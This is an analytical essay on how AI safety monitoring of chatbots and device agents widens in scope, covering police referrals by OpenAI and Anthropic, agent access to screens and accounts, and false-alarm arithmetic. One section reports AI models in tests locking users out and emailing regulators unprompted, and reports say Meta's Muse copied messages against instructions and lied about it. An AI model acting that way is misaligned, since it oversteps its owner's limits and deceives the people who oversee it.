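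OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' content, which limits how far it can look for patterns. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* previews a way to analyse their data without letting staff read it. The system would discard the content after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This would extend monitoring to more people but reveal much less about them than the process for ordinary users does. OpenAI does not say in the preview whether a signal could lead to a police referral.

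### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

The October post also gave OpenAI's first quarterly total of referrals to law enforcement, which was more than 200 between July and September 2026. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post did not name the countries or agencies that received them, give the number of arrests or charges, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. The post also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser threshold led to more referrals.

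The total is small, at roughly one referral per quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse to NCMEC about 300 times as often as it makes these referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

The number looks larger compared with the demands OpenAI receives from governments, which the company counts in three categories. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name or payment records. Content requests, typically search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT replied. Governments make emergency requests when they claim that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

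| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content and requests for non-content data both rose about elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT gained users over that time, but police and prosecutors also seem to have learned that its records can be useful.

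Governments made the 146 content requests over six months, whereas OpenAI made the 200 referrals in three. If most referrals include some of the user's messages, OpenAI now volunteers conversations to the police more often than governments demand them. That would probably be true even if content requests had doubled again by the autumn. OpenAI's staff can make a referral on their own judgement, whereas a government usually needs a judge to approve a search warrant.

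OpenAI has been much more sparing with user data when the police say there is an emergency. Its report for the second half of 2025 shows that it disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests. Some of the requests may have been incomplete or concerned people for whom it had no data. Under its policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026), the company must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury before it discloses data in an emergency. The rule for referring users to the police is similar, but in those cases OpenAI also finds the evidence itself.

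#### The Brazilian case

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

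The police held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. They must therefore have arrested him around 20 June, after OpenAI made the referral. The case may well be a success, but it is not one of the 200, because that figure covers a later quarter.

His lawyer denies the accusation. According to Rijo, the lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers, who are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that ChatGPT treated the exchange as fiction, or that it repeatedly urged him to seek help and he ignored it.

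Leaving out ChatGPT's replies does little for the user's privacy, because his own messages are the more private part of the conversation. Omitting them could also protect OpenAI if ChatGPT had encouraged him. Companies often have good reason to share as little as possible, but a company in that position is not well placed to decide alone which parts of a conversation the police should see.

### Anthropic's referrals and other companies' rules

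Anthropic's process is similar. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right away. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and she had just got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers judged them serious enough to report (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Deputies arrested her at home by the end of the month.

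The messages specified a target, a weapon and a time, so they might well have met even OpenAI's old threshold. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies now report vaguer threats. It better illustrates what the police may do with a referral. Prosecutors charged the woman with making a written threat of violence, a felony that can bring up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told officers that she used Claude like a diary. The messages that alerted the police to a possible attack are also the alleged crime. A court may have to decide whether messages to a chatbot can count as a threat to a sheriff's office if the writer did not expect anyone else to read them.

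Anthropic's published terms say that it discloses user data to governments only through valid legal process, except in emergencies. As Dellinger describes the exception, the company must believe that the emergency could lead to imminent physical harm or death, and that prompt disclosure may prevent that outcome. The exception does not specify harm to others, so it could cover a user's suicide, which OpenAI's rule for adults leaves out.

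Anthropic also publishes figures on government requests. In the second half of 2025 it received two requests for content, 20 for other user data and none that claimed an emergency. These figures do not include the referrals it makes itself. According to a Tom's Hardware headline linked by Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the Florida case is at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, though that count may include other companies' chatbots.

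Google and Meta have long had similar emergency exceptions in their general policies on police requests. Each company may disclose data if it believes that this could prevent death or serious physical injury, and Google has given suicide prevention as an example. These policies were written for services such as email and social media, and they give little detail on how alarming a conversation with an AI assistant must be before a reviewer calls the police.

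### Creep or correction?

All six parts of the scope of OpenAI's monitoring have widened since August 2025.

| When | What OpenAI changed | Part of scope that widened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Said it would tell parents, or if necessary the authorities, about suicidal teenagers | Harm sought, who receives the result |
| By February 2026 | Allowed referrals without a stated target, means and timing | Threshold for acting |
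| April 2026 | Gave more weight to patterns across conversations | Data examined |
| May 2026 | Let adults nominate a trusted contact | Who receives the result |
| July and August 2026 | Extended parents' alerts to bans for violence, and announced alerts for eating disorders | Harm sought |
| October 2026 | Announced automatic endings for chats fixated on violence, and stricter limits for all predicted minors | What is done with the result, people covered |
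| November 2026 | Began sharing child-abuse signals with other companies | Who receives the result |

The Tumbler Ridge case is one argument for seeing the change as a correction. Under the old rule, the company did not alert the police to a person who later killed eight people, and the new rule is still aimed at violence against others. Keeping the old rule after that failure only to avoid the appearance of function creep would be hard to defend to the victims' families.

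The change can also be read as what Naarttijärvi would probably call a safeguard rollback, because of who made it and when. No legislature voted on it, and OpenAI seems to have loosened its threshold for reporting users to the police before telling the public. It seems to have explained the change only when ministers demanded answers about a massacre.

Under the definition of function creep, a change counts as an open extension if the decision to make it carried the same weight as the original decision. The original rule was only a company policy, so a later policy that the company announces openly carries equal weight. Most of the steps in the table therefore count as open extensions. The change of threshold does not, at least for the period before February 2026. This test is easy to pass because the original decision had so little public scrutiny.

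OpenAI also faces more pressure to report users than to hold back. Failing to report an attacker becomes international news, and families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued the company. Someone it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came, and might not want publicity anyway. The complaint from the Brazilian farmer's lawyer is unusual because it reached the press. A company that responds only to visible mistakes will keep lowering its threshold for reporting users, even if each change seems reasonable.

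Despite that pressure, OpenAI has not begun reporting every suicidal adult user to the police, even though families have also sued it over conversations that they say contributed to harm to their children. Its April 2026 policy mentions notifying the police only when there is a risk to others, and the trusted contact feature introduced in May lets users choose who is notified. This suggests that a company can keep a monitor narrow in one respect while widening it in others.

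On the evidence so far, the new threshold looks more like a correction than creep, though OpenAI should have announced it at the time. The spread of parental alerts looks more like gradual creep, because each new category is a small addition to a system that parents already use. It is impossible to say whether the police threshold has continued to fall. An increase from 20 referrals a quarter to 200 would suggest a very different rule, while an increase from 180 to 200 might only reflect growth in users. OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. But the first will cover July to December 2026, after the threshold changed, so it will not allow a before-and-after comparison unless OpenAI adds figures for 2025.

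## What changes when the monitor is an agent with screen, file and sensor access

OpenAI's reviewers see what people type or upload to ChatGPT. An agent on a phone or computer could also see what its owner writes to a sister or reads in bed, and hear what the owner says near a microphone.

Giving a monitoring agent access to the screen, files and sensors mostly increases familiar risks, but two differences are new. A company uses ordinary sentences to tell a language model what to look for, so it can extend the search by adding a sentence. An agent can also act on what it finds, occasionally without instructions.

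### What current assistants can reach

In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents called dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among their tasks. A dot works on its own computer in the cloud, so it has access to its owner's information mainly through accounts rather than the phone's screen. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the owner and uses the apps the owner connects.

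Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026), an AI-written article that an editor reviews, says these apps can include email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and Apple. When a dot has no task, it looks through whatever it can access for ways to help. In OpenAI's own example, it finds a car insurance price increase in the owner's email and looks for a better offer. During this background work, it can read but cannot send or change anything until it moves on to an ordinary task.

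Computer History is a feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac. According to IT Brief Australia, it records clicks, typing and switches between apps, and replaced an earlier test version that took screenshots. It gets this information from the Mac's accessibility features, which are meant to help disabled people use a computer with tools such as screen readers. *Dear diary*, a guide to the feature by the security company Kaspersky, says it reads the text on the screen and text the owner is still typing. It doesn't record sound, look at photos or read masked passwords. The feature is off by default, and the owner chooses which apps and websites it covers.

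Meta's agent, Muse, also asks for broad access. Before Muse was released, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that it would manage email and track spending in users' bank accounts. Later that month, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported that Muse had copied Apple Messages to Meta's cloud despite an explicit instruction not to. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* adds that the agent then lied about what it was doing. These reports do not establish how often this happens, but they suggest that the permissions a user sees may not describe what an agent reads.

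The Windows feature Recall takes frequent screenshots so that the owner can search for something seen earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, then delayed it after security researchers found that other programs could easily read its records. The version Microsoft released widely in April 2025 is optional and encrypts the screenshots. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says the screenshots stay on the computer and that Microsoft cannot see them.

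Google's Gemini assistant can read an Android phone's screen when its owner asks for help with it, and can send messages or make calls through other apps. Apple handles some requests on the iPhone and sends harder ones to servers that, according to its *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), don't retain the user's data or let Apple's staff read it. An iPhone's owner can also pass a request to ChatGPT. If the owner has connected a ChatGPT account, that account's data preferences apply, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

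Camera glasses extend this access to whatever is in front of the wearer. In April 2025 Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban glasses that the AI features that use the camera would stay on unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. It also removed the setting that let them keep their voice recordings out of its cloud.

### What the makers say they monitor

The makers have published much more about what their assistants can do than about any search for dangerous users.

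| Product | What it can reach | Safety monitoring the maker discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dots | Connected apps, websites, ChatGPT's memory | Checks on the agent's actions; ChatGPT's general rules on misuse |
| Computer History | Text and activity on a Mac's screen | None documented for the log itself |
| Muse | Email, bank accounts, contacts | None documented for what it reads on the device |
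| Gemini on Android | The screen, calls and messages, on request | Human review of some chats; a separate scam detector on some phones |
| Apple's assistant | Messages, photos and other personal data on the phone | None documented in the assistant; the nudity warnings run separately |
| Recall | Pictures of the screen | None documented; a filter tries to leave out passwords and card numbers |
| Meta's camera glasses | What the wearer sees and says to the assistant | None documented for what the camera sees |

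None of these companies has documented a monitor that searches a whole device for serious crimes and reports what it finds. The closest to a device-level safety monitor is Scam Detection, which Google began testing on Pixel phones in November 2024. A small model on the phone analyzes call audio for signs of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, and warns the owner. Google says the audio stays on the phone, so the intervention is local only.

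Most of what OpenAI discloses about dots concerns stopping the agent from harming its owner. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace, owner-written rules, and a separate check before a dot acts. It is less clear what happens if a dot finds a death threat in its owner's email. The company's referral rule grew out of conversations in which the user makes the threat. A mailbox can also contain threats from other people, so applying the same rule there would raise a new question about whom to report.

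It is hard to accuse a company of function creep on the basis of its privacy policy alone, because these policies tend to give companies wide powers. OpenAI says it may use information in ChatGPT's health feature to prevent "fraud, illegal activity, or misuses of our services". A company with such a policy could add many kinds of monitoring without going beyond its stated purpose.

### A target written in plain words

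Unlike a hash list or an ordinary classifier, a language model can often search for something new as soon as its operator describes it.

Suppose a company instructs its assistant to "warn the owner if a message threatens to kill someone". An employee changes "kill" to "harm", and a year later adds "or encourages people to break the law". The assistant would now flag a plan to block a road in protest. If the instructions are stored on the company's server, the company can make these changes without updating the phone.

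Widening the monitoring could cost even less than in Volokh's camera example. The city still needed face-recognition software, whereas an assistant that summarises messages can already interpret them.

According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Meta's internal instructions direct its Muse agent to map users and the people they know. This mapping is part of how the assistant works, not a search for crime, but a company could use similar instructions to specify a safety monitor. The public learned about Meta's instructions because a journalist obtained them.

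In one respect, written instructions make it easier to keep a monitor narrow, because an auditor can read them and compare them with last month's version, which is impossible with the billions of numbers inside a classifier. If companies had to publish the instructions for their safety monitors, a change from "kill" to "harm" would be easy to spot.

But the wording does not determine how a model will apply it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this on videos that owners of Ring home cameras had posted online. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet whether a crime was happening in each video and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a crime. The models almost always answered that no crime was happening or that they could not tell, yet they recommended calling the police for between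 20% and 45% of the videos.

The two questions seem likely to get similar answers, so a company that switched from one to the other might think it was only rewording its instruction. After allowing for other factors, the researchers also found that some of the models were less likely to recommend the police in mostly white neighbourhoods, even though the question didn't mention race. These models are now very old and today's are far better at interpreting video, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still a good reason for auditors to test a monitor's answers as well as read its instructions.

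As with the Swedish phone records that Naarttijärvi studied, a monitor's scope can also widen while the wording of its instructions stays the same. A newer model told to look for "signs of grooming" might pick up hints across months of messages that an older one would miss. That would protect more children, but the model would also read everybody else's conversations much more closely.

### Ring's search for lost dogs

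Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, has already given households a search tool whose target could change. In September 2025 it announced Search Party, which looks for lost dogs in recent recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras when their owners report them missing. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the video. Ring turned the feature on by default for many outdoor cameras.

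There was little public reaction until February 2026, when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. The advertisement showed cameras across a neighbourhood looking for a lost dog, and many viewers pointed out that they could look for a person in the same way. A few days later, Ring and Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate readers, cancelled a partnership they had announced the previous October. The partnership would have let police forces that use Flock's software ask Ring owners for video. Ring said the work needed more time and resources than it had expected, and that no customer's video had gone to Flock.

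404 Media soon published an email that gave the critics some support. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had written to employees in October 2025 that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that he could see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring replied that Search Party does not process human biometrics, which include faces, and that camera owners choose whether to share anything.

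Both can be true, since the email describes an ambition and the reply describes the current product. Ring had meanwhile announced that its cameras would also look for smoke and flames during wildfires, which few people would mind. It had also introduced Familiar Faces, an optional feature that recognises regular visitors. Ring therefore has a network that searches many homes' recordings at once and, separately, software that recognises people. It has not combined them, so this is not yet a case of function creep. But it shows that a company may have a wider use in mind when it introduces a narrow one, and that users can't learn this from a statement about what the product does today.

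The reaction is also evidence that people sometimes notice when monitoring expands to new uses. A television advertisement drew attention to the expansion after a settings page had failed to. Ring dropped its partnership with Flock but kept the search feature.

### People who never agreed to the terms

Unlike an agent's owner, people who write to the owner or visit the house usually have no chance to accept the agent's terms or turn it off. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the question of what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads the user's mail and calendar.

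Muse makes the question more pressing because the map TIME describes includes people who do not use the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that Meta's services have 3.9 billion users whose details could enter the agent's memory through their friends and relatives. Walsh (2026) gives the harshest account in the commentary *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, which says that Muse updates its profiles hourly. Walsh also notes that Meta presents Muse as secure and private. Even if Muse is secure against hackers, it could still hold a detailed profile of someone who has never opened it.

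Agents mostly enlarge an existing problem with other people's data, because they read across many apps and remember what they find. Email providers have always handled messages from people who are not their customers, and photo libraries are full of other people's faces. Kaspersky describes a case that goes further, in which someone sends a message that deletes itself after an hour. If the recipient uses Computer History and has not excluded the messaging app, a summary may remain on the recipient's Mac after the message is gone, and the sender has no way of knowing.

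A safety monitor would add a risk for people who text the device's owner, and they could do very little about it. For example, a woman might text a friend, "I'm going to kill my brother, he's eaten my lasagne again", and the friend's assistant might flag it. The woman has no account with the company, so she would receive no warning and have no decision to appeal. But she might be easy to identify, since the friend's contacts include her full name and address.

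Reading what other people send would also make such a monitor valuable to victims, as in Levy and Robinson's proposed grooming warnings. The intrusion on the sender is easiest to defend when only the person at risk receives the warning.

### An agent that can act on what it finds

When a scanner detects an illegal image, it follows the steps its designers programmed. An agent with an email account can choose from more actions, and some models have taken actions that nobody requested.

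The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the safety report published with those models in May 2025. Testers placed Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where the people it worked for were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it command-line access to a computer and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under these conditions, the model frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one published example, it found that a pharmaceutical company planned to falsify clinical trial results and reported the company to American regulators.

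Anthropic wrote that earlier models had also done this, but less readily. It gave no rate and chose the conditions to bring out extreme behaviour, so the test cannot show how often an assistant would report its owner in ordinary use. An employee who found faked trial data might well report it too, and be right to. But an employee can check whether the data is real or ask a colleague, whereas the model sent its email about data that had been invented for the test.

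*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) examined what leads models to report misconduct. The researchers staged a range of misconduct and gave the models tools for contacting outsiders. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complex task or more obvious alternatives to reporting.

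Anthropic tested 14 models with *Petri* (2025), its open-source tool for automated model testing. Some attempted to report organisations for conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. They seem to have followed the familiar plot of a whistleblowing story. A safety monitor that reacts to how a situation sounds could wrongly report people for writing fiction or making dark jokes.

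Anthropic has continued to track the behaviour, and its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still reported infrequent cases. In its constitution, a document on how Claude should behave published a month earlier, Anthropic asks the model to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option" for now. Its reasons include that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has no arrangements for reports from an AI.

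The constitution is a sensible response and a good example of a limit that depends on written text. Anthropic could reverse the limit by editing a paragraph and training the next model on the new version. Anthropic published the document, so people could at least see the change.

Unprompted reporting only partly fits the definition of function creep. The agent uses a finding in more ways, and perhaps sends it to more recipients, but no company or police force has decided to use the system in a new way. Koops's idea of a system's "proper activity" still helps, since nobody who installs an assistant to sort email expects it to write to a regulator. Limiting a monitor therefore requires restricting the agent's behaviour as well as the company's.

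The test conditions were unusual in 2025 but are less so now. A dot can use email and a browser, has standing instructions from its owner and looks for things to do between tasks. OpenAI's separate check before a dot acts and its rule that background research is read-only reduce the danger, but may not remove it, because agents sometimes do more than their owners asked. Techkoll reports that OpenAI flagged 19.7% of its own test runs because a dot went outside its assignment when given many tasks in a row. The tests were presumably hard on purpose, and going outside an assignment could be as minor as tidying a folder.

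### Logs kept to watch the agent

An agent that can spend money or delete files needs a record of what it did, so that its owner can find out what went wrong. The record inevitably includes information about the owner too, because the agent works inside the owner's accounts.

According to OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT agent*, the since-retired predecessor to dots, the agent navigated websites by taking screenshots of its browser. The screenshots stayed in the user's history until the user deleted the chat, and then on OpenAI's systems for up to 90 days. Authorised staff and outside contractors could view them to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the company's models. Screenshots taken for navigation therefore had at least four other uses from the start.

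Computer History records even more. In tests that Kaspersky cites, two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 entries, or one every two seconds. The app keeps these on the Mac for up to 48 hours and has a model turn them into short summaries. OpenAI says it does not keep the hidden chats in which the model writes them, except where the law requires it. But the summaries are plain text that other programs on the Mac can open. When ChatGPT uses a summary to answer a question, OpenAI stores it under the same rules as an ordinary conversation. Police with a warrant for someone's chats might then find a description of what that person did in an unrelated app.

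Once records exist, people want them for other purposes. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, September 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations to improve the answers, not to look for crime. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that OpenAI anonymises the conversations first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes logs of agents' actions that businesses can use for audits, for preventing leaks and for finding documents in lawsuits, so an employee's agent can produce evidence about the employee.

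A check on the agent is difficult to separate from a check on its user, because the same analysis can serve both. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives two reasons for examining related interactions together: someone may pursue a harmful aim over many requests, and an agent may carry on after its user has told it to stop. This analysis is part of OpenAI's monitoring of business customers, which does not let staff read the content and does not cover personal devices.

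That design shows that a company can watch for both kinds of trouble without reading everything, but it has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible CSAM so that staff can review and report them. For some other customers, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs that no person reviews "unless required by applicable law". A future law could require more human review without OpenAI changing its promise.

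The risk from logs is therefore mostly a larger version of an old one, which Paul Bernal saw wherever someone holds data. But good safety practice favours keeping logs. A company that deletes everything immediately protects its users' privacy but may be unable to explain why its agent emptied someone's bank account.

### A phone with an agent in its operating system

The sharpest public dispute about such access began in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the agent has a special permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets it read the screen and tap buttons in any app, and that apps cannot distinguish its taps from a person's. The Doubao phone does not need apps to grant it access, unlike Samsung's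 Galaxy S26, which mainly requests access through official channels.

Within days, several of China's largest apps had blocked the phone. WeChat, which people in China use for messages, payments and much else, said the phone had triggered security controls. Alibaba's shopping site, Taobao, and its payment service, Alipay, also refused the agent. Banks worried that they could not tell a customer's actions from the agent's. Some users found that a bank balance on the phone also appeared on other devices where they had signed in to Doubao.

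ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone uploads pictures of the screen for each step of a complicated task, but that the server does not store them or use them for training. Defenders of the phone also suspected the apps of protecting their business, since an agent that orders dinner for someone draws attention away from the app and its advertisements. That suspicion was reasonable, because WeChat's owner, Tencent, would have had a commercial reason to block even a safe agent.

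The problem affected more than one manufacturer. A Chinese research institute examined six phones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility features to read everything on the screen and operate the phone without notifying the owner. Some agents turned this access off after finishing a task, but others left it on after ordering a taxi.

The complaints that Sacks describes were about fraud, privacy and commercial power, not a search for criminals. The dispute is still relevant to safety monitoring because it shows how hard it is to say what an agent's access is for. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law, argues that when software acts autonomously, it becomes impossible to determine the final purpose of collecting the data. A taxi app uses location access for a fairly clear purpose, whereas an agent uses screen access for whatever its owner might ask for next. Almost any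 later use can therefore seem to fit the original purpose.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, made a broader version of this criticism in 2025, warning that agents were "threatening to break the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system by joining separate services and mixing their data. Signal's encryption cannot protect a message from an agent that reads the screen. In May 2025 Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default on Windows, but an app can block access only if the operating system allows it.

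The makers usually reply that the owner is in control. Microsoft made Recall optional and keeps its screenshots on the computer, OpenAI lets people choose which apps a dot can use, and ByteDance leaves the agent's long-term memory off until the owner enables it. These controls improve on the first version of Recall and address the worry that an assistant will collect data its owner does not want it to have. They give the owner's correspondents less protection, and none of them limits what the company may later ask the assistant to look for in data it already has permission to read.

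Whittaker's warning about access is persuasive, but access alone does not make an agent a monitor. No maker has announced that its agent will report what it sees in other apps, and such reporting would be harder with Recall, which stores its data locally, than with an agent that sends screenshots to a server. Cloud-based agents are more likely to become monitors because their makers already have reviewers, referral rules and a stream of readable data.

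Chinese regulators had not settled any of this by March 2026. People in the industry told Sacks that officials were waiting, perhaps deliberately, to see the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. Waiting gives them better information, but it also repeats the pattern of most of the older cases, where the public decision came only after people had started to rely on the new use.

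## What wider monitoring gains, and how often its alarms are wrong

An AI agent that reads everything on a phone would give a safety monitor more chances both to find someone in danger and to raise a false alarm. People who want monitoring to extend wherever harm might appear think finding more people in danger is worth the extra false alarms. Whether they are right depends heavily on how common the harm is.

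### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Let p be the share of users who present the harm, s the share of those users whom the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake. Among N users, the monitor correctly flags psN people and wrongly flags (1 − p)fN. The number of users cancels out, so the share of alarms that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

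Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. The company can choose a strict threshold, which flags 90% of those 1,000 (s) and 0.1% of other users (f), or a loose one, with s = 95% and f = 1%.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planners caught | 900 | 950 |
| Planners missed | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 1,000,000 |
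| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The strict monitor wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its alarms are wrong, because harmless users outnumber planners by 100,000 to one. The loose threshold catches 50 more planners but produces about 900,000 more false alarms, or 18,000 for each extra planner. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only displayed a helpline number, but not if it sent police to someone's door.

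Under the formula, alarms are right more often when a monitor looks for a more common problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 times the rate of violent planning in the example. With the strict monitor's values of s and f, about 57% of alarms about suicide would be right. A company that extends a monitor from violence to suicide could therefore increase the share of its alarms that are right, but it would also have to decide what to do about 135,000 people in real distress.

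Monitoring more data is riskier than it appears in the example if the false-alarm rate applies to each message rather than each person. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, someone whose assistant reads 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mistakes tend to cluster on people who write crime novels or make dark jokes with friends, so fewer people would trigger false alarms, but each of them would trigger many.

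### What reviewers can and cannot fix

Human review can remove most false alarms. Suppose reviewers in the example dismiss 99% of them and pass on 95% of the real cases. With the strict threshold, the police would receive reports on 855 planners and 1,000 harmless people, so nearly half the reports would be right. With the loose threshold, they would receive reports on about 900 planners and 10,000 harmless people, so only about 8% would be right, even with reviewers this accurate.

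Reviewing the alarms would also take far longer with the loose threshold. At five minutes per alarm, it would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 52 full-time reviewers, compared with about 8,400 hours and five reviewers for the strict threshold. A company that loosens its threshold without hiring has to review each case faster or leave some cases waiting.

Slow review seems to be a problem at OpenAI. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One former worker felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. A backlog matters most in the cases that justify reading private messages, because a report about an imminent attack is useless a week later.

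Reviewers cannot find people planning harm if the software never flagged them, and they cannot undo the intrusion on the harmless people whose conversations they read. Conversations are also harder to judge than pictures. A moderator can usually see that a photo of a beach is not abuse, but a threat to kill a brother may look the same whether the writer is joking or serious.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

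The best real-world figures concern CSAM, which American companies must report to NCMEC, the national clearing house. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling related reports, so the count can drop by millions without any change in the amount of abuse.

OpenAI's figures have similar limits. The company made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. Its total for the first half of 2026 was 69% higher. It detects the material by hash matching and with a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. OpenAI notes in the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about one user or one file, and that it counts later additions to serious cases as further reports. It also counts a picture again if it turns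 up in another account. The totals therefore do not show how many offenders or children are involved.

When Facebook examined its reports from October and November 2020, it found that more than 90% of the content was identical or visually similar to something it had already reported. Copies of six videos made up more than half. The company also looked at 150 accounts it had reported and estimated that over 75% of the people had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared a video in outrage, for example. Those reports were correct about the content, but most did not identify a person who posed a danger to children.

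Police figures show what is left after further checks.

| Country and year | Reports from NCMEC | What the police found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 2021 | 102,842 | Passed 20,038 to local forces |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | Confirmed 852 as CSAM; judged 471 to be false alarms |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | Judged 99,375 not to be relevant to a crime |

A report can go unused without being a false alarm. In Ireland, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 11% of reports were false alarms, but only 20% were confirmed CSAM. The others fell between the two, for instance because the police could not establish enough to act. A report may also be unusable because the picture is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. Each unusable report still takes up police time. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (Stanford Internet Observatory,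 2024) concluded that American police struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger.

The EU's temporary exemption for voluntary scanning required the European Commission to evaluate the results. In 2023 the Commission reported that it had too little data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, although it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. Companies had counted different things, and governments often could not link reports to convictions or identified children. A second evaluation in 2025 also could not settle the question. By then, legislators had extended the exemption once without knowing the system's error rate or results.

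#### A photo for the doctor

The best-known false alarm began in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's photo service, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him, according to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

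The police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. They concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator could not reach him to say so, because Google had also cut off his email and phone number. Google refused to restore the account even after he showed it the police report.

Checking against a list of known images would not have flagged this photo, because it was new. The software correctly recognised that it showed a naked child, and only the reason for taking the picture made it innocent. An assistant on the father's phone could have judged the photo correctly if it had read the nurse's request. This is a fair argument for giving a monitor more context, but the monitor would have to read the family's medical messages.

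### Fewer false alarms from a better classifier

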